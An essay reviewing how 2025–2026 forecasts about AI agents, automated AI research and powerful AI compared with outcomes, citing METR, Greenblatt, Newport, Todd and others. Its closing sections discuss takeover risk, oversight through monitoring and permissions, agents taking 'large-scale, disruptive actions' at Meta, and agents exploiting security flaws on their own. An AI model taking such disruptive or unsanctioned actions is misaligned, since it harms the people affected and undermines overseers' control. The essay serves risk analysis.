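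Google DeepMind said AI was writing most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the first deserves more weight because it includes figures.

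METR, an outside organization, spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

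### Ordinary companies

AI laboratories are a favorable place for agents because their staff know the models well and can use the newest ones as much as they like. For ordinary firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence. It uses records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not.

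Programmers became more productive at writing code with both simple assistants and agents, but the gain did not fully carry over into more finished software or changes in employment. With agents, review was the bottleneck, because colleagues took longer to check each change, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision. The firm Faros AI found the same pattern among 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* reports that individual gains persisted in the firm's data up to May 2026, while review time, faults per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster than the gains.

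This bears on the harder part of Altman's January 2025 prediction, that agents might change what companies produce. Agents had changed how much code programmers wrote, but writing code is an earlier stage of production.

Outside programming, most companies in 2025 were not yet using agents in production. Kell (2025), in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?*, cites a Deloitte survey in which 30% of organizations said they were exploring agents and 11% said they were using them in production. Capital One, for example, built an agent that answers car buyers' questions and books test drives, and the bank said it was 55% more successful at turning inquiries into sales. Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent product since October 2024. The agent on Salesforce's own support site could not answer some customers' questions and took too long to answer others, so the company had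 to improve it after launch.

These examples satisfy the weakest reading of Altman's forecast, that some agents would do paid work. They also show why the use of agents lags behind their abilities, since companies have work to do that a better model does not eliminate. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at McKinsey, told Kell that besides building agents, companies had to write new rules and decide who oversees the agents.

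In August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found no broad loss of jobs to AI, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A gap this large is a reason for new graduates to worry, but it is weaker evidence about agents in particular, since a chatbot can also do some of a junior employee's work, and a downturn in hiring at technology firms would affect many of the same occupations.

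### Altman's own verdict

Altman returned to the subject twice in 2026. In March, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock, he said AI had crossed into "major economic utility" over the last few months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He said it had gone from simple help with coding to complex tasks in many kinds of office work, and that companies would very soon trust agents with tasks lasting days or weeks. Altman was talking to people who finance data centers and had a strong reason to be upbeat. But "the last few months" go back no further than the end of 2025, so by his own account agents became really useful at the very end of the year he had named, or just after it.

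In May, Sam Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions* (2026). In March, he had said that almost every company making layoffs was blaming AI, whether or not AI was the reason.

Altman's admission was about jobs and adoption, not what agents can do. In the same talk, he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology. He gave the example of his own inbox, where he had let an AI answer his emails and Slack messages, labeled as coming from "Sam's AI", but soon pulled back. According to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, this had little to do with the quality of the replies. Altman found that he wanted to deal with people himself.

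## What critics and defenders concluded

Around the end of 2025, critics judged the year of agents more harshly than Altman later did. The best-known critics, who are often quoted together, disagreed about what had gone wrong and what would happen next.

### Newport, Marcus and Karpathy

Newport objected that agents had succeeded only in programming. He thought the industry had some reason to expect that success to carry over to other work, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce was already predicting a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. But by the end of the year, no agent had done for other office jobs what Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had done for programmers. Newport concluded that nobody yet knows how to build the promised digital employees.

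Newport also proposed responding only to what AI can already do, rather than to forecasts. His example was a newspaper article by the educator Sal Khan, who warned that AI would displace workers on a scale many people do not realize. Khan's evidence included a remark that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of the staff at a call center, and Newport questioned who was making that claim.

That is a good question about the call center, but a poor rule for planning. OSWorld scores rose so quickly that government rules written for the agents of October 2025 would have covered obsolete products within a year.

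Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told Newport that large language models, the technology inside both chatbots and agents, could never deliver on the promises. "They're building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools," he said. If he is right, more computing power will not help and the industry needs a different technology.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objected to the schedule. He said on Patel's podcast that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that "Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate name than "year of the agent". Newport writes that Karpathy "implicitly agreed" with Marcus, but Karpathy still expects agents to work, after about a decade.

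A reliable general office agent would refute Marcus. It would make Newport's column outdated without making it wrong about 2025, and it would count against Karpathy only if it arrived well before the mid-2030s. No such agent exists as of December 2026, and leading agents still fail most of the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

Marcus has nevertheless done badly at predicting AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that this progress would be rapid, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) points out that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward each, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.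 These results should lower confidence in Marcus's judgment of what AI can never do, even though mathematics is different from office work.

### The agents Newport left out

Newport dates the success of Claude Code and Codex to "previous years", which excludes it from the record for 2025. But Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released the Codex agent that May. The mistake may have arisen because OpenAI had used the name Codex in 2021 for a model that completed lines of code but was not an agent.

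So the two products Newport measures all the others against date from the year he calls a failure. His statement that "none of that ended up happening" is therefore too strong. A reader who commented on his column was closer to the truth in saying that they had expected the year of AI agents and got only the year of coding agents.

Altman's forecast looks more accurate if coding agents are counted, though less so than their later success suggests. Experienced developers were slower with AI in METR's trial in early 2025, and the big improvement came late. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that progress in coding agents had exceeded their expectations over the previous three to five months. By then, Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion. Newport published his column in January, in the middle of this change.

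### Scoring the forecasts

AI Forecast Ledger is a website that grades public predictions about AI. In September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts and marked four as missed, including Altman's about agents and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

The site's treatment of another forecast suggests a demanding standard. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the technology would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job. His forecast was about ability, but the site tested whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marked him wrong because their number had grown. The site's news feed, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), links Altman's entry to a report on Meta's abandoned plan to cut some teams by 60 percent as it turned to AI. If the site also judges Altman's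 forecast by whether AI replaced staff, "missed" is the right verdict for 2025, though the "first AI agents" could join a workforce without replacing anyone.

*Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change*, a small prediction market on Altman's sentence, set an even higher bar. For a "yes", news networks had to report mass layoffs of office workers because of AI by the end of 2025, or total factor productivity in American business had to grow by more than 5% for some reason other than a recession or recovery. This measure compares output with the labor and capital that went into it, and usually grows by around 1% a year. Traders at one point put the chance of a "yes" at 10%, but Altman's forecast could easily have come true without either event.

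Todd scored numerical forecasts, his own included, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the Ledger. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. This was more bullish than most forecasts, and AI reached 94% by September 2026. Other forecasters also expected too little:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
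|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting world events) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the scenario *AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
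| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026, though not yet formally validated |

Company leaders were the main exception. Todd finds them slightly too optimistic and suggests that reading their "in six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. The two forecasts of agents' work fit this rule. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code in three to six months, and at Anthropic this took roughly nine to 16 months. Altman's forecast was for 2025, and by his own account AI became economically important only around the end of that year.

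Most of Todd's questions concern test scores and revenue, which AI companies work hard to raise. Forecasters were off by less than two percentage points on the share of work done with AI's help, which is the question closest to Altman's forecast. Todd also agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. His verdict is therefore compatible with the Ledger's. AI's abilities grew faster than most people expected, but companies changed more slowly than the boldest reading of Altman's sentence implied.

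*AI 2027*, the source of the $38 billion forecast, is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was at about 65% of the expected pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. On this evidence, even one of the most aggressive public forecasts was late by months or a few years.

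### Greenblatt's milestones for powerful AI

Amodei's forecast of powerful AI is not yet due, and his definition leaves room to argue about whether it has come true. In November 2025 Greenblatt proposed a test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets powerful AI as AI that can do the following with almost no human help:

- carry out AI research at least about as fast as people do;
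- do the remote part of scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as false if AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

He also worked out what should happen on the way. He took the schedule in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027, and read off the milestones. The task lengths are for a capable engineer who has no special knowledge of the task:

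| Date | Research engineers work faster by | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Much more | Virtually all of them |

Greenblatt thought progress would be three or four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look like the March row.

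AI agents appear to have missed the September milestone badly on ordinary work inside an AI company. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help only 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which falls short even of the March milestone. Anthropic's agents may do better, and OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, but neither is likely to explain the gap between tasks that take hours and tasks that take months.

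Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data, along with Google's, to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate agents. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the tasks projected from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage on real work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Greenblatt had assumed a ratio of about two, but at a 50% success rate. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, though his allowance for the messiness of real work was probably too small.

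For one kind of work, though, agents reached the September milestone months early. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt described giving agents two very large software projects. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up after themselves.

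The agents could do this because they could check their own progress with little effort. An agent writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats the process many times. A bad decision wastes some time but seldom ruins the project. Greenblatt estimated that for software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, agents already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years. He had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about four times METR's figure, but it turned out to be about twenty times.

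This also helps explain the failure Newport noticed. An agent can test a program in seconds, but it has no comparable test for a marketing plan. Greenblatt found that agents' judgment, which such work requires, was still poor and improving more slowly than their other skills.

As a result, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Eight months earlier, in August 2025, he had lowered his forecast. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he judged full automation within three years to be about half as likely as he had thought at the start of the year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists another post by Greenblatt, in whose title he says he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos really had made Anthropic's employees four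 times as productive.

METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before moved other forecasters much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, Anthropic's prediction of "early 2027" will be off by less than a year.

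This is a large change to base mainly on one report, and Lorica notes that much of the report's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Naam and Lifland's group mostly disagree about whether fast progress on well-defined tasks will carry over to messy ones. Benchmarks may not settle this soon. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

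### From missed forecasts to low risk

The disappointments of 2025 can also seem reassuring about safety. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The company leaders' forecasts about agents were wrong.
2. So the people who make such forecasts are unreliable.
3. So agents are incompetent and will stay that way.
4. So there is little risk from agents acting on their own.

None of the critics discussed here defends the whole argument, though each of its claims has some support.

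Newport and the Ledger both say that Altman's forecast failed. They are right if the forecast was that agents would replace employees or do general office work, but it came true if it was only that some agents would do paid work. Amodei's forecast of powerful AI cannot fail before 2027.

Newport also treats the forecasters as unreliable, and reporting on the leaders gives his view some support. In May, Fortune (2026) described both Altman and Amodei as backing away from their warnings about office jobs. But skeptics have poor records too. Luu checked the claims of Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited skeptics, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025.

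Careful forecasters have also erred by expecting too little. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR estimated it at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. Even if company leaders' forecasts were worthless, that would be a reason to ignore them rather than to expect agents to improve slowly.

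Only Marcus comes close to saying that agents will stay incompetent, and he bases this on the nature of language models, not on missed forecasts. Newport says that nobody currently knows how to build digital employees, and Karpathy expects agents to work eventually. Examples of current failures cannot settle whether agents will stay incompetent. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, describes a chatbot that agrees to go first at rock-paper-scissors and loses every round. When asked why, it suggests that its opponent must be good at reading robot minds. This is good evidence that the chatbot did not understand its own situation, but weak evidence about later systems, since the rewriting of Bun came only eighteen months after Devin's failures at Answer.AI.

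Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to concluding that the risk is low, but for different reasons. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and institutions had to adapt. They expect AI to become much more capable. But they argue that organizations will give agents important work only after the agents have proved reliable in less important work, and that people can keep control with monitoring, limited permissions and other ordinary safeguards. They regard a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals as a speculative risk.

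Their argument is stronger than the one based on missed forecasts because better agents would not refute it. It is weakest when applied to AI companies, which adopt AI quickly. Researchers at these companies already use agents heavily to build the next models, so the caution of banks and hospitals offers little protection against an accident at an AI company.

Incompetent agents can also be unsafe. The report on Meta's abandoned plan described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions", which an unreliable agent can do as easily as a capable one. Agents are also better at some tasks than others. Greenblatt found them quite good at discovering and exploiting security flaws on their own, which matters far more to safety than whether they can use a drop-down menu. Marcus does not treat weak AI as harmless either. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training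 the most powerful systems.

Examining particular models is a better way to argue that the risk is low. METR did this with access to private company data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are reassuring about the July models but less so about their successors.

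Some researchers are now far more worried than one would expect from the leaders' original dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. Mowshowitz adds that many skeptics remain.

Greenblatt doubted the early dates but still took the danger seriously. In the post where he gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance, he called even that figure "very concerning". He thought AI at least as capable as Amodei's "powerful AI" was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He also thought society was "massively underpreparing" for it. On his view, if the 2027 forecast proved wrong, society would have a few more years to prepare for the same risks.
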